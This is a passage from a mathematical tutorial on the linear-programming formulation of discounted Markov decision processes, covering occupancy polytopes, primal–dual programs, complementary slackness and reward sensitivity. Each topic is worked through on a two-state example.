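The earlier policy with occupancy measure (3/10, 3/10, 0, 2/5) moves out of state 1 with probability 1/2 and always moves out of state 2. Splitting it at state 1 gives (stay, move), whose occupancy of state 1 is 3/4, and (move, move), whose occupancy of state 1 is 1/2. The weights are (3/10)/(3/4) = 2/5 and (3/10)/(1/2) = 3/5. So tossing a fair coin on every visit to state 1 has the same occupancy measure as choosing one of these two policies before the start, (stay, move) with probability 2/5 and (move, move) with probability 3/5, and following it throughout. Each policy must contribute 3/10 to the occupancy of state 1, and (stay, move) has the smaller weight because it spends more time there.

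### Vertices, edges and faces

The vertices of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. If a policy randomises in a state that it visits, we can split its occupancy measure x into a positively weighted average of several points of the polytope, one for each action it takes there. These points differ because each gives occupancy to a different action in that state, so x is not a vertex.

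Let x be the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, and suppose x is an average of two feasible points y and z. Since y and z have no negative entries, both must be zero wherever x is zero. They therefore use only the actions of the deterministic policy. By part 2 of the theorem, both are occupancy measures of that policy, so y = z = x and x is a vertex.

The rest of the shape is easiest to describe under the positivity condition, which requires every policy to give every state positive occupancy. When γ is below 1, the condition holds if every state has positive starting probability. When the condition fails, deterministic policies that differ only in states they never reach share a vertex. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows this for problems with a fixed number of steps.

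If every state has |A| actions, the polytope has dimension |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states, because there are |S||A| variables and |S| independent flow equations. The equations are independent because the columns for any one deterministic policy form the invertible matrix I − γP_π^T. The inequalities do not reduce the dimension further, since a policy that gives every action positive probability has an x with no zero entries, and small changes to such an x keep it nonnegative. Müller and Montúfar get the same dimension from the derivative of the map from policies to occupancies, and for the dimension alone they need only one policy of this kind to reach every state.

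With 20 states and 10 actions in each, the polytope has dimension 180 and 10²⁰ vertices, but 20 equations and 200 inequalities are enough to describe it.

A face of a polytope is the set of points where some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope. Vertices are faces of dimension 0 and edges are faces of dimension 1. Every face of the occupancy polytope comes from setting some entries x(s,a) to zero. Under positivity, x(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) is zero exactly when π(a|s) is zero, so this is the same as forbidding those actions in those states. Each face of the occupancy polytope therefore corresponds to the face of the set of stationary policies where the same actions are forbidden.

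The set of stationary policies is also a polytope. In each state, the possible action probabilities form a simplex, which is a segment for two actions, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A policy picks one point from each simplex, so the set of policies is the product of the simplices. Müller and Montúfar prove that the occupancy polytope has the same face structure as this product, meaning the same number of faces of each dimension, joined in the same way. For two states with two actions each, the product is a square and the occupancy polytope is the kite, a distorted square. For three such states, the occupancy polytope is a distorted cube.

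An edge of the product keeps the action probabilities fixed in every state except one, where it shifts probability between two actions. Neighbouring vertices of the occupancy polytope therefore correspond to deterministic policies that differ in exactly one state, and every vertex has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours. The sides of the kite join policies that differ in one state, and its diagonals join policies that differ in both. A point inside the kite belongs to a policy that randomises in both states.

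Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the corresponding facts about vertices and edges for long-run average cost in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, under the assumption that every stationary policy has a single recurrent class. They also give the conversion from a point on an edge back to a policy. With discounting, the same formula holds with state occupancies in place of stationary distributions. If the point has weight b on the first policy and 1 − b on the second, and the policies differ in state s, the decision maker should use the first policy's action in s with probability

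b d₁(s) / ( b d₁(s) + (1 − b) d₂(s) ).

Halfway along the edge from (stay, move) to (move, move), the policy stays in state 1 with probability (3/8)/(3/8 + 1/4) = 3/5, even though the two endpoints have equal weight.

For a given reward, the optimal occupancy measures form a face, as *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) describes for problems with fixed-length episodes. In the example this face is the single vertex of (move, stay). If staying in state 1 earned 1.5 instead of 1, the normalised return would be 2.25 − 4.5v. The whole edge v = 0, from (stay, stay) to (move, stay), would then be optimal, and the action chosen in state 1 would not matter.

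### Mixtures of deterministic policies

Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, and each vertex is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Every policy therefore has the same occupancy measure as some mixed policy that picks one deterministic policy at random before the start and follows it throughout.

Denardo and colleagues showed in 2008 that the mixture needs at most m + 1 deterministic policies, where m is the number of actions with positive occupancy minus the number of states with positive occupancy. Feinberg and Shwartz had already proved a bound of this kind in 1996. The new part of the 2008 result is that the policies can form a chain in which each differs from the next in exactly one state, and that the chain can start with any deterministic policy that uses only actions with positive occupancy.

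Their algorithm removes one policy at a time. For example, x = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) uses four actions in two states, so m = 2 and three policies are enough. The first policy is (move, stay), whose occupancy measure is (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0). It gets weight 1/3, the largest multiple that fits inside x, because 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 uses up all of x's frequency for staying in state 2. The next policy must therefore move in state 2, which gives (move, move). The remaining frequency of moving in state 1 is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, and (move, move) has an occupancy of 1/2 there, so its weight is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. The last policy is (stay, move), with the remaining weight of 1/3. The average of the three occupancy measures, (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0), (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) and (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4), is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

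The mixture is not unique. An equal mixture of (stay, stay) and (move, move) also gives x, because x is the centre of that diagonal of the kite. Some points allow only this kind of mixture. Denardo and colleagues give an example with two states that the process never leaves and two actions in each, where the policy chooses between the actions with equal probability. The polytope is a square and x is its centre. Any chain of three policies runs along two sides of the square, and the centre lies on the diagonal between the ends of the chain, so the middle policy always has weight 0.

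If only the returns under d reward functions need to match, rather than all of x, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies is enough, however many states there are. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) prove this in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* for a broad class of processes, including ones with infinitely many states. With one reward function, two policies are enough, because any achievable return lies between the returns of the worst and best deterministic policies.

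These mixtures do not always reproduce a policy's distribution over trajectories. Denardo and colleagues cite a 1987 example by Feinberg of a process with only two deterministic policies, in which no randomised stationary policy has the same trajectory distribution as any mixture of the two. Reproducing the distribution exactly requires mixtures of deterministic rules that may also depend on the time or the history.

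### The set of value functions is not convex

Policies can also be represented geometrically by their value functions. In the two-state process, each stationary policy gives a point (V(1), V(2)), its value from each starting state. The set of these points does not depend on the start distribution. In *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues (2019) prove that for any finite discounted process the set is a finite union of polytopes, but the union need not be convex and may cross itself. They also call such a union a polytope, using the word more broadly than we do here.

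Their main tool is the line theorem. If a policy varies in only one state, its value functions form a line segment, and one end of the segment is at least as good as the other from every starting state. This gives the outline of the set in the example. Let p be the probability of moving out of state 1 and q the probability of moving out of state 2. Then:

- With p = 0, V(1) is always 2, and V(2) falls from 6 to 1 as q rises from 0 to 1.
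- With p = 1, V(1) is half of V(2), and the point runs from (3, 6) to (0, 0).
- With q = 0, V(2) is always 6, and V(1) rises from 2 to 3 as p rises.
- With q = 1, V(2) is half of V(1), and the point runs from (2, 1) to (0, 0).

The segments for p = 0 and p = 1 cross at (2, 4), and both reach that point at q = 1/4. There, staying in state 1 is worth 1 + 2/2 = 2 and moving is worth 4/2 = 2, so V is (2, 4) for every p. For smaller q, moving out of state 1 is better, and the values fill the triangle with corners (2, 6), (3, 6) and (2, 4). For larger q, staying is better, and they fill the triangle with corners (2, 4), (2, 1) and (0, 0). The set of value functions is therefore two triangles that touch only at (2, 4).

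This set is not convex. The values of (move, stay) and (stay, move) are (3, 6) and (2, 1), and their average, (2.5, 3.5), lies outside both triangles. Choosing between the two policies with a fair coin toss before the start achieves that average, but no stationary policy does. The stationary policy that matches this mixture's occupancy measure stays with probability 3/4 in both states and has the value function (2, 4). The mixture and this policy both have an average value of 3 over the start distribution, but their values differ in each state. A stationary policy can always match a mixture's occupancy measure under one start distribution, so the occupancy polytope is convex, but it cannot always match the mixture's values from all states at once, so the set of value functions may not be.

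The match between vertices and deterministic policies also fails. The point (2, 4) is a corner of both triangles, but every policy with that value function randomises in state 2. Dadashi and colleagues give examples of such corners and of deterministic policies whose values are not corners. Still, every value function is a weighted average of the value functions of deterministic policies. The optimal value function, here (3, 6), is a corner attained by a deterministic policy, and it is at least as good as every other point in both coordinates.

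In the example, all policies with the value (2, 4) have q = 1/4 and differ only in state 1. Dadashi and colleagues describe a crossing like the one at (2, 4) as a point where two policies share a value function but differ in both states. With two states and two actions in each, that is impossible unless all policies have the same value function. If two policies share V and differ in a state, the two actions there must be equally good under V. If that held in both states, V would be the value function of every policy.

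Algorithms that work with value functions can also leave the set of achievable values. Starting from (0, 0), repeated substitution in the Bellman equation passes through (1, 3) and (1.5, 4.5) before it re-enters the bow tie at (2.25, 5.25). Those two points are outside the bow tie, so no stationary policy has those values. By contrast, every feasible point in the occupancy polytope is the occupancy measure of a policy, which can be recovered by dividing each state-action entry by the total for its state.

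## The two dual programs and how the optimal policy is recovered

The normalised return is linear in the occupancy measure, and the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, the occupancy program:

maximise r·x subject to

Σ_a x(s′,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′,

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair (s,a).

Like every linear program, it has a dual. The dual has one variable V(s) for each state, and we call it the value program:

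minimise (1 − γ) μ·V subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every pair (s,a).

Here μ·V is the value averaged over the start distribution. The constraints are the Bellman inequalities, and the slack of a pair is the amount by which its inequality holds:

slack(s,a) = V(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the occupancy program has |S||A| variables and |S| equations, while the value program has |S| variables and |S||A| inequalities. We assume that every state has positive start probability. The next section drops this assumption.

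### Why the value program finds the optimal value function

The Bellman optimality equation sets V(s) equal to the largest of several expressions, one per action, and the maximum makes the equation nonlinear. Requiring V(s) to be at least as large as each expression gives linear inequalities, but these have many more solutions, such as V = (100, 100) in the two-state process. Minimising V removes the unwanted solutions.

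Cevher proves this by repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which maps a function V to a function TV. A feasible V satisfies V ≥ TV in every state. Applying T to a larger function never gives a smaller result, so TV ≥ T(TV), and repeating this step gives a decreasing sequence that converges to the optimal value function V*. In the example, the feasible point (8, 10) leads to (5, 8), (4, 7), (3.5, 6.5) and (3.25, 6.25), and the limit is (3, 6). Every feasible V is therefore at least V* in every state. Since V* is itself feasible, it is the only minimiser for any positive weights μ(s).

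For the two-state process the four inequalities simplify to

V(1) ≥ 2, V(1) ≥ V(2)/2, V(2) ≥ 6, V(2) ≥ V(1)/2,

and the objective is (V(1) + V(2))/4. The feasible region is unbounded and has two corners, (3, 6) and (12, 6). The minimum is 9/4 = 2.25, at (3, 6). At the other corner, both of the constraints that hold with equality belong to state 2, so a corner of this region need not correspond to a policy. The region also touches the set of achievable value functions, the two triangles of the previous section, only at (3, 6). No policy's value function exceeds V* in any state, and no feasible V falls below it.

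### Deriving each program from the other

The Lagrangian of a constrained problem is its objective plus a multiplier times the violation of each constraint. For the occupancy program, let V(s′) be the multiplier of the flow equation for s′:

L(x,V) = r·x + Σ_{s′} V(s′) [ (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) − Σ_a x(s′,a) ].

Each bracket is zero when x satisfies the flow equations, so L(x,V) = r·x for every feasible x, whatever V is. Collecting the terms that contain each x(s,a) gives

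L(x,V) = (1 − γ) μ·V − Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) slack(s,a).

For a fixed V, maximising L over all nonnegative x without enforcing the flow equations gives an upper bound on the best return, because dropping constraints cannot lower the maximum. If the slack of some state-action pair is negative, increasing x for that pair raises L without limit, so the bound is infinite. Otherwise, the bound is (1 − γ) μ·V. The lowest bound over all V is the optimal value of the value program.

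With V = (2, 6), for example, moving out of state 1 has slack 2 − 3 = −1, so L has no maximum. With V = (3, 6), L = 2.25 − 0.5 x(1, stay) − 4.5 x(2, move), which is at most 2.25.

The same function L also gives the occupancy program. Let x(s,a) ≥ 0 be the multiplier of a Bellman inequality. For fixed x, L is linear in V, and the coefficient of V(s′) is the bracket for s′. If any bracket is nonzero, L is unbounded below over V. If all are zero, L = r·x. The highest lower bound is therefore the maximum of r·x over the occupancy polytope. V(s) may have either sign because the flow constraints are equations, while x must be nonnegative because the Bellman constraints are inequalities.

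*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) attaches an extra multiplier λ(s,a) to each constraint x(s,a) ≥ 0. Setting the derivative with respect to x(s,a) to zero then gives V(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + λ(s,a), so λ(s,a) is the slack in the constraint on V for that state and action. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (Wang, 2017) works with L directly, as a game in which one player chooses V to lower L and the other chooses x to raise it.

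### Which program is the primal

Authors disagree about which program to call the primal. Either choice is valid, because the dual of the dual is the original program. Some, such as Cevher and Wang, start from the Bellman equation and derive the value program first, with the frequencies as its multipliers. Brekelmans et al. and Belomestny et al. start from the frequencies and call the value program the dual. This second choice fits a common textbook form of the primal, which minimises a linear function of a nonnegative vector subject to linear equations. *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) uses this form for its general primal, and the occupancy program has the same form if we minimise −r·x.

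The labels "primal" and "dual" matter mainly when reading proofs. For Cevher, a "primal feasible" point is a V that satisfies the Bellman inequalities, but for Brekelmans and colleagues it would be an x that satisfies the flow equations. The labels also affect accounts of the method's history. Cevher's slides credit Manne with the program over value functions, although the unknowns in Manne's papers were frequencies.

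Cost-minimisation problems also reverse the signs. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) maximise over value functions that lie below the cost of every action and minimise cost over the frequencies.

### The gap between the two programs

For any x in the occupancy polytope and any V at all,

(1 − γ) μ·V − r·x = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) slack(s,a).

To prove this gap identity, multiply the flow equation for each state s′ by V(s′) and add over the states:

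Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) V(s) = (1 − γ) μ·V + γ Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Moving the last term to the left and subtracting r·x from both sides gives Σ x(s,a) slack(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ·V − r·x.

Along a single run, the identity is a telescoping sum, one in which neighbouring terms cancel:

V(s₀) = [V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + …

After n brackets, the remainder is γⁿV(sₙ), which goes to zero as n grows. Averaging over runs and multiplying by 1 − γ weights each state-action pair by its occupancy, which gives the first formula of the proof again. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, prove the identity this way for problems with a fixed number of steps.

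Weak duality follows. If V is also feasible, every slack is nonnegative, so r·x ≤ (1 − γ) μ·V. For example, V = (8, 10) has slacks 3, 3, 2 and 6, and gives the bound 18/4 = 4.5. The policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step has x = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and return 1. The bound exceeds this return by 3.5, which is the average of the four slacks.

To prove strong duality, take V = V*, which satisfies every Bellman inequality because V*(s) is the maximum over the actions. Let π be a greedy policy, which picks a maximising action in each state, and let x* be its occupancy measure. Each state-action pair has zero slack if π uses it and zero occupancy otherwise, so the sum on the right side of the identity is zero and r·x* = (1 − γ) μ·V*. By weak duality, no feasible x has a higher objective value than x* and no feasible V has a lower one than V*, so both are optimal.

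This argument requires only a solution of the Bellman equation, which exists for every finite discounted process, rather than the general strong duality theorem for linear programs. It also shows that a greedy policy is at least as good as every other policy, including history-dependent ones, because the occupancy measures of all these policies lie in the same polytope.

In the two-state process V* = (3, 6), and the slacks are:

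- staying in state 1: 3 − 1 − 3/2 = 0.5
- moving out of state 1: 3 − 0 − 6/2 = 0
- staying in state 2: 6 − 3 − 6/2 = 0
- moving out of state 2: 6 − 0 − 3/2 = 4.5

With V = V*, the gap identity gives the exact loss of any policy, as the sum of its occupancies times these slacks. At the four vertices it gives:

| Policy | Occupancy measure | Sum of occupancy × slack | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
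| (move, stay) | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) | 0 | 2.25 |
| (stay, stay) | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 2 |
| (stay, move) | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) | 3/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 4.5 = 1.5 | 0.75 |
| (move, move) | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1/2 × 4.5 = 2.25 | 0 |

The sum and the return add up to 2.25 in every row. Two mistakes make up the loss in the third row. Staying in state 1 accounts for 0.375 and moving out of state 2 accounts for 1.125, although the policy spends only a quarter of its time in state 2.

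### Slack and advantage

The slack under V* is V*(s) minus the value of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards, so its negative is the advantage under the optimal policy. Müller and Cayci (*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, 2024) note that this advantage is never positive and is zero exactly for the optimal actions. They multiply values by 1 − γ, so in their units the two nonzero advantages would be −0.25 and −2.25.

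The gap identity holds even if V violates the Bellman inequalities, so we can also use the value function V^π of a policy π that is not optimal. The negative slack is then the advantage under π, and for any other policy with occupancy measure x,

r·x − (1 − γ) μ·V^π = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · advantage(s,a).

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the performance difference lemma. The policy (stay, stay) has V^π = (2, 6). Moving out of state 1 has an advantage of 6/2 − 2 = 1, and staying in either state has an advantage of 0. The policy (move, stay) has an occupancy of 1/4 on the pair (1, move), so it raises the objective by 1/4, from 2 to 2.25.

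### Reading off the policy

An optimal policy can be recovered from either V* or an optimal x. Given V*, the policy takes an action in each state s that maximises r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′). Given an optimal x, the policy is π(a|s) = x(s,a)/d(s), the same formula that recovers a policy from any feasible point. In the example, x = (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) has d(1) = 1/4 and d(2) = 3/4, so the policy moves in state 1 and stays in state 2, both with probability 1.

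The two methods agree because of complementary slackness. A feasible x and a feasible V are both optimal exactly when

x(s,a) · slack(s,a) = 0 for every pair.

By the gap identity, the duality gap is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. An optimal x therefore gives positive occupancy only to actions with zero slack under V*, which are the greedy actions. Conversely, any feasible x that uses only greedy actions is optimal.

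Since every state has positive occupancy here, the recovered policy is greedy in every state. Its value function is therefore V*, so the policy is optimal from each starting state, not only on average over μ. Changing the start distribution to μ = (0.9, 0.1) changes the optimal occupancy measure to (0, 0.45, 0.55, 0) and the optimal return to 1.65, but the policy is still (move, stay). *Linear Programming Methods* states the general result that the same set of columns is optimal for every positive start distribution.

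A deterministic policy depends only on which entries of x are positive. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Methods and Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this to treat learning the optimal policy as finding the basis of the optimal x, the set of columns in use. Its theorem assumes that the optimal policy is unique.

### When several actions tie

If two actions in a state both have zero slack, the occupancy program has more than one solution. Suppose again that staying in state 1 earns 1.5 instead of 1, which makes the whole edge between (stay, stay) and (move, stay) optimal. V* is still (3, 6), but now 1.5 + 3/2 = 3, so both actions in state 1 have zero slack. The midpoint of the edge is x = (1/4, 1/8, 5/8, 0), and the policy recovered from it stays in state 1 with probability 2/3. Its return is 1.5/4 + 15/8 = 2.25, the same as at both ends.

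When a dual program has several optimal solutions, a solver may return any of them, and each one gives an optimal policy. Müller and Cayci state that a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it uses only optimal actions in each state, with any probabilities. We can therefore break ties separately in each state. The set of optimal stationary policies is convex, unlike most sets of policies with equal return.

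The value program still has the single solution V*, but that solution becomes degenerate, meaning that more constraints hold with equality than there are variables. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes this link between several optimal policies and degeneracy. In the modified example, the three constraints V(1) ≥ 3, V(1) ≥ V(2)/2 and V(2) ≥ 6 all hold with equality at (3, 6), although there are only two variables.

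### What an approximately optimal solution guarantees

If x satisfies the flow equations exactly, the recovered policy has occupancy measure x. So if the return of x is within ε of the optimum, the policy's normalised return is also within ε, and its expected discounted reward is within ε/(1 − γ). For problems with a fixed number of steps, Guo and Laurière prove that an ε-suboptimal policy gives an ε-suboptimal solution, and vice versa.

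The loss ε is an average over the start distribution, and the loss from one particular state can be larger. Since V*(s) − V^π(s) is never negative, no single state can account for more than the whole average, so

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε / ((1 − γ) μ(s)).

The policy (stay, stay) has ε = 0.25, which gives a bound of 0.25/(1/2 × 1/2) = 1 on the loss from each state. The actual loss from state 1 is 3 − 2 = 1, so the bound can hold with equality.

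An approximately optimal x also cannot use a bad action often. If its return is within ε of optimal, the gap identity with V* implies x(s,a) ≤ ε/slack(s,a). In the example with ε = 0.01, the occupancy is at most 0.02 for staying in state 1 and at most about 0.002 for moving out of state 2. When a slack is tiny, the bound is weak, and x can be far from x* even though their returns are nearly the same.

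We can measure ε without knowing V*, because any feasible V gives the upper bound (1 − γ) μ·V on the best return. For example, V = (3.25, 6.25) gives the bound 2.375. The policy (move, stay) has return 2.25, so it must be within 0.125 of the best. It is in fact optimal, but this bound is too loose to prove that.

Numerical algorithms often satisfy the flow equations only approximately, and then r·x is no longer the return of any policy. For example, the entries of x = (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) are nonnegative and sum to 1, but the flow equation in state 1 would require 1/4 to equal 1/4 + 1/8. The objective is r·x = 2.5, more than any policy can earn, while the recovered policy is (stay, stay), which earns 2. A slightly infeasible x can therefore have a higher objective value than the optimum and still give a suboptimal policy. Wang warns that a small error in the linear program can lead to an arbitrarily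 large error in the policy.

The weighted slack Σ x(s,a) slack(s,a), computed with V*, is a safer measure in this case. Wang proves that if x is any probability distribution over pairs that gives each state an occupancy of at least (1 − γ)/|S|, then the recovered policy satisfies

max over s of [ V*(s) − V^π(s) ] ≤ |S|/(1 − γ)² × Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) slack(s,a).

The distribution does not have to satisfy the flow equations. In the example the factor is 2/(1/4) = 8 and the weighted slack is 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual loss from state 1. But the factor grows quickly, reaching 200,000 with 20 states and γ = 0.99. Wang gets a smaller factor, without |S|, by assuming that all policies have similar stationary distributions. Here this assumption only improves an error bound, and the first bound holds without it.

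### Values as prices

The multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the optimal value changes with the constraint's right-hand side. In the flow equation for s, the right-hand side is the start mass (1 − γ)μ(s), so V*(s) is the rate at which the optimal return changes with the start mass in s. In the example, each state has start mass 1/4, and the optimal return is 3 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/4 = 2.25. Moving 0.1 of start probability from state 1 to state 2 shifts 0.05 of start mass and raises the return by 0.05 × (6 − 3) = 0.15, to 2.4.

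In most linear programs, such prices are valid only for limited changes, because a large change makes a different vertex optimal. For example, the workshop in the first section would stop paying 2 for an extra day once it had enough days to use all its fabric. In the linear program for a Markov decision process, the prices hold for every start distribution, because the same policy is optimal for all of them.

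The entries of x also measure how sensitive the optimal normalised return is to each reward. If x* is the unique solution, a small increase in r(s,a) raises the return at the rate x*(s,a). Adding 0.1 to the reward for staying in state 2 raises the return by 0.075, and adding 0.1 to the reward for moving out of state 1 raises it by 0.025. A small increase in the reward for an action with zero occupancy doesn't change the return, because the reward must rise by the action's slack before the action is worth taking.

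### How errors in the rewards change the policy

In practice the rewards are often estimates, so we need to know how wrong they can be before the program returns a different policy. Write the rewards as r = (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) in the usual order. Under (move, stay), the values are V(2) = 2r₃ and V(1) = r₂ + r₃, and the slacks of the two unused pairs are

slack(1, stay) = (r₂ + r₃)/2 − r₁

slack(2, move) = (3r₃ − r₂)/2 − r₄.

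The policy is optimal exactly when neither is negative. At r = (1, 0, 3, 0) they are 0.5 and 4.5, as before. Changing one reward at a time gives these ranges:

| Pair | Reward | Occupancy | Slack | (move, stay) stays optimal if the reward is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | at most 1.5 |
| 1, move | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | between −1 and 9 |
| 2, stay | 3 | 3/4 | 0 | at least 2 |
| 2, move | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | at most 4.5 |

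The slack for an unused action is exactly how much its reward can increase before the current policy stops being optimal. Changing the reward of a used action also changes the values of the states that lead to it, so we have to recompute V*.

Suppose the true reward for staying in state 1 is 1, but the model has 1.4. The program still returns the optimal policy, (move, stay), so the error causes no loss. If the model has 1.6, the program returns (stay, stay) and predicts a return of (1.6 + 3)/2 = 2.3. The true return is 2, which is 0.25 below the optimum. The loss is 0.25 for any error between 0.5 and 5. Above 5, the modelled reward exceeds 6, which makes leaving state 2 for state 1 look better than staying. The program then returns (stay, move), which loses 1.5. Overstating the reward for moving out of state 2 by up to 4.5 causes no loss, but beyond that the program returns (move, move),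 which loses the entire optimal return of 2.25.

If every reward may be wrong by up to e, the estimated difference in return between two policies with occupancy measures x and x′ is off by at most e Σ |x(s,a) − x′(s,a)|. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* states the same fact for fixed-length episodes, treating the distance between occupancy measures as the largest difference in return that an adversary can create by choosing bounded rewards. The occupancy measures of (move, stay) and (stay, stay) are at distance 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and their returns differ by 0.25. An error of 0.25 in every reward is therefore enough to make the two policies tie, half of what the table allows for a single reward. Since the entries of each occupancy measure sum to 1, the distance is never more than 2, so a policy that is optimal for the estimated rewards loses at most 2e in true normalised return.

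We can also use the same inequalities for inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding the rewards that could explain the behaviour of a decision maker whose occupancy measure we know. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use strong duality to describe these rewards in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. An occupancy measure x is optimal for r exactly when some V satisfies the Bellman inequalities and makes the gap (1 − γ) μ·V − r·x zero. Both conditions are linear in r and V together, so a linear program can search over rewards.

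When a demonstrator is known to be within ε of optimal, Kim and colleagues require only that the gap be at most ε. With several demonstrators, they keep the rewards that satisfy all the conditions. The set can still contain useless rewards. A reward that is the same for every state-action pair makes both slacks in the example zero, so every policy is optimal for it and behaviour alone cannot rule it out.

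## The start distribution must reach every state

The previous section assumed that every state has positive start probability. Without this assumption, the two programs still give the best return from μ, but the policy we read off can be wrong in states that the process never visits from μ.

The exact requirement is the positivity condition introduced earlier, that d(s) > 0 for every state s and every policy. For γ between 0 and 1, a policy gives s zero occupancy only if it has no chance of reaching s from μ. The condition therefore means that every policy must have some chance of reaching every state. It is enough to check deterministic policies, because if a randomised policy never reaches s, then neither does a deterministic policy that always takes one of the actions the randomised policy might take in each state.

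We can also test the condition for a state s without listing policies. We remove s, then keep removing any state where every action has some chance of leading to a removed state. Some policy avoids s exactly when every possible start state remains at the end.

Two simpler conditions are sufficient, and Müller and Montúfar prove both in their 2021 paper:

- γ is below 1 and μ is positive everywhere. The discounted flow into a state cannot be negative, so the flow equation gives d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s) > 0.
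- γ is above 0 and every transition probability is positive. The entries of x sum to 1, so the flow into s is at least γ times the smallest transition probability. This works even if every run starts in the same state, and also at γ = 1, where a positive μ no longer helps.

Neither condition is necessary. If a process has one action per state and always alternates between two states, it reaches both from either start.

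### Starting only in state 2

Suppose every run of the two-state process starts in state 2, so μ = (0, 1). The positivity condition fails, because a policy that stays in state 2 never reaches state 1. The four deterministic policies now give:

| Policy | Occupancy measure | Normalised return | Value from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| (move, stay) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
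| (stay, move) | (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| (move, move) | (0, 1/3, 0, 2/3) | 0 | 0 |

The first two policies share a vertex, so the kite becomes a triangle. If a fraction m of the runs started in state 1, the two policies would have separate vertices, (m, 0, 1 − m, 0) and (0, m/2, 1 − m/2, 0). The side between them shrinks to a point as m falls to 0.

The triangle is still exactly the set of achievable frequencies, because the proof of that theorem does not use positivity. The program still finds the best return from μ, which is (1 − γ)V*(2) = 3.

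However, policies and occupancy measures no longer match one to one. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) states this property under the positivity condition. Every policy that stays in state 2 has the vertex (0, 0, 1, 0) as its occupancy measure, whatever it does in state 1, so the recovery formula x(1,a)/d(1) gives 0/0. The choice in state 1 does not matter as long as every run starts in state 2. But if a run starts in state 1, staying forever earns 2 and moving earns 3, and the optimal x does not show which is better.

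The shared vertex also has only one positive entry, although there are two flow equations. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) contrasts this with the case of strictly positive μ, where every basic feasible solution has exactly one nonzero entry per state and therefore determines an action in every state.

### Optimal from μ and optimal from every state

A policy π is optimal from μ if μ·V^π = μ·V*. It is optimal from every state if V^π = V*. The occupancy program maximises the return from μ, so by itself it guarantees only the weaker property. The difference between the two returns is

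μ·V* − μ·V^π = Σ_s μ(s) [ V*(s) − V^π(s) ].

No policy has a value above V* in any state, so none of the brackets is negative. The sum is therefore zero exactly when V^π(s) = V*(s) in every state with positive start probability. If μ is positive everywhere, every policy recovered from a solution of the occupancy program is therefore optimal from every state.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives this argument for general state spaces, where the two value functions agree "almost surely" under μ. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) qualifies the solution of the value program in the same way.

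The argument also explains why every positive μ leads to the same policies, as noted in the previous section. They are exactly the policies with V^π = V*, and μ does not appear in that condition. (Constraints on the policy remove this independence, and the best policy can then depend on μ.)

If a policy is optimal from a state s, it is also optimal from every state it can move to from s, because a loss there would lower its value in s. A policy that is optimal from μ is therefore optimal in every state it visits, so the positivity condition is enough even if some start probabilities are zero.

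If the optimal x has d(s) > 0 in every state, which can be checked after solving, the recovered policy is optimal from every state, even if other policies avoid some states. For example, let every run start in state 1. The policy (stay, stay) never reaches state 2, so the positivity condition fails. But the optimal occupancy measure, (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), covers both states and gives the correct policy (move, stay).

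### Why an arbitrary solution of the value program will not do

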